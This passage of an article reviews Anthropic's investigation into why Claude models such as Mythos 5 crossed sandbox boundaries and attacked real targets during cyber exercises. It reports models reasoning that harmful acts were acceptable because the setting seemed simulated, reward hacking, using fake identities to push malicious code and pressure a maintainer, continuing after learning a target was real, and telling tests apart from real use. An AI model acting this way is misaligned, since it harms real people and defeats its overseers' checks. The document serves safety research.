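Anthropic has other reservations. The auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than a fixed exercise would. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The ranking of the models may also depend on how the auditor works, though Mythos 5's rate is so far above the rest that the auditor's design seems unlikely to explain the gap.

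A second set of tasks involved ordinary programming and data work that a model couldn't finish without testing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross that boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The behaviour therefore isn't limited to hacking exercises. Here too the result depends on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 did use outside files or credentials when Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox.

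Anthropic has made these scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on whether models publish harmful material to public package registries.

### Do models trained in simulations assume they are in one?

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. Anthropic suggests that this may bias a model towards concluding that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. If so, the incidents would be an unusual kind of failure under distribution shift, because the model would have learned something that was true throughout training and became false only when it had access to the real internet.

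In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000, the model reasoned that a reckless, dishonest or destructive act was acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks in which faults blocked the intended solution. The model was right about being in a simulation every time, so the outcomes would not have corrected the habit.

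However, training doesn't seem to have strengthened it. In that group of tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in training, 0.21%, but scored much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic tested for biased reasoning.

A strong prior expectation also can't fully explain the Mythos 5 run. Suppose a model starts by assigning a 99% probability to being in a simulation, then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its probability of being online should rise to only about 17%. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence should raise it to about 80%. Mythos 5 saw far more than two such pieces, so it must have been misreading or discounting them.

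The copies that classified 79% of the outputs as real had been through the same training. If training alone had made Mythos 5 treat everything as a simulation, the copies should have done the same. The original run also had its prompt, its task and hundreds of its own earlier actions.

The other two incidents fit the hypothesis poorly, because Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. A bias from training may well have contributed to the two incidents in which models did describe their environments as simulated. A proper test would require training otherwise identical models with different shares of simulated environments, which Anthropic doesn't report having done.

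### The search for a cause

Anthropic also searched its training records for all kinds of biased reasoning. By the end of training, a classifier flagged mild forms in roughly 2% to 3% of episodes for each of five models. In the most common form, which made up 42% of the flagged episodes in Mythos 5's training, the model noted that a step broke the rules and then took it because the tests wouldn't check for it. Rates stayed flat or fell during training, which suggests that training wasn't generally rewarding the behaviour.

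To compare finished models, Anthropic ran each one five times in 12 simulated scenarios and had a language model score its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. None of eight older models, from Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, scored unusually well, and most averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, which is worse than Mythos 5. Yet the older models that also took the simulated flag exercise did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5 did, so biased reasoning can't be the only thing that set Mythos 5 apart.

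Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, is another suspected cause. In an experiment described in August, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed such cheating. In later simulations, that model attacked systems outside its sandbox. Anthropic then built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with exploits so easy that the test measured willingness more than skill. A version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight production models never did.

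The experiment is good evidence that faulty training environments can cause this sort of behaviour, but it used a high concentration of them. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10% of those in use for cheating, broken tasks or misconfiguration. It concludes that such faults probably contributed to the incidents, but says it has found no single root cause.

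### Rewarding a model for giving up

In some training environments, Anthropic teaches a model when to stop. It takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic had a few early environments of this kind when it was training Mythos 5, and it trained one version of the model with them and one without. Its alignment tests at the time showed only a slight difference between the two. Employees found the version trained without the environments much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without them, which it now considers a mistake.

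The evidence comes from two branches that split midway through training. At the split, the model averaged about 5.2 on the 10-point scale for biased reasoning. The average fell to 4.1 in the branch that became Mythos 5 and to 2.8 in a branch with more of these alignment environments, a drop about twice as large.

The two branches share their early training, so far fewer other differences could explain the gap than in a comparison of unrelated models. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models on 12 scenarios, and it measures how they reasoned, not how much harm they did. The released version was also trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. If the other branch wasn't, the penalty could explain part of the gap, since an agent that has learned not to ask questions may be less inclined to ask whether a target is in scope.

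Resampling offers some independent support for the idea that models need an acceptable way to fail. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task with a command, give its reasons and receive no penalty. The model quit within four turns every time when researchers restarted it just after its target had gone down, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when they restarted it during its long deliberation about whether the internet was real. The option apparently works best before a model has put much effort into an alternative. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, so a working command might have prevented that incident.

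The worry about laziness was reasonable, although Anthropic no longer thinks these environments caused much of it. A model that gives up whenever a tool returns an error is useless for long tasks. Experiments by Lv and colleagues showed that learning to decline impossible tasks does little to help a model recover from errors it can work around. An agent needs practice at both, and at telling whether a task is impossible or an error can be worked around.

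### What outside investigators have found

A separate incident involving Mythos 5 was less reassuring. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model a similar exercise, this time deliberately leaving internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. In one run, it tried unsuccessfully to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

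In this case, telling the model the truth didn't reliably stop it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found Mythos 5 often continued after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It frequently acknowledged that it could do harm and went ahead anyway. The unambiguous line that always blocked the original route in the package incident is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

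When Anthropic reran the model from one point in this transcript, it began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

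Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. It may attack more freely if it takes the environment for a harmless practice range, as in the simulated flag exercise. A study listed in METR's *Notes* in November compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell them apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like bait.

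METR is also independently investigating the four original incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, covers an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. As of late November 2026, METR's *Updates* listed no findings from the investigation, although METR publishes its main research reports elsewhere.

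Two other METR publications from that period address other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. A longer investigation, published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* For now, nearly all the detailed evidence about why the models acted as they did in the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained them. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of the most serious incident.
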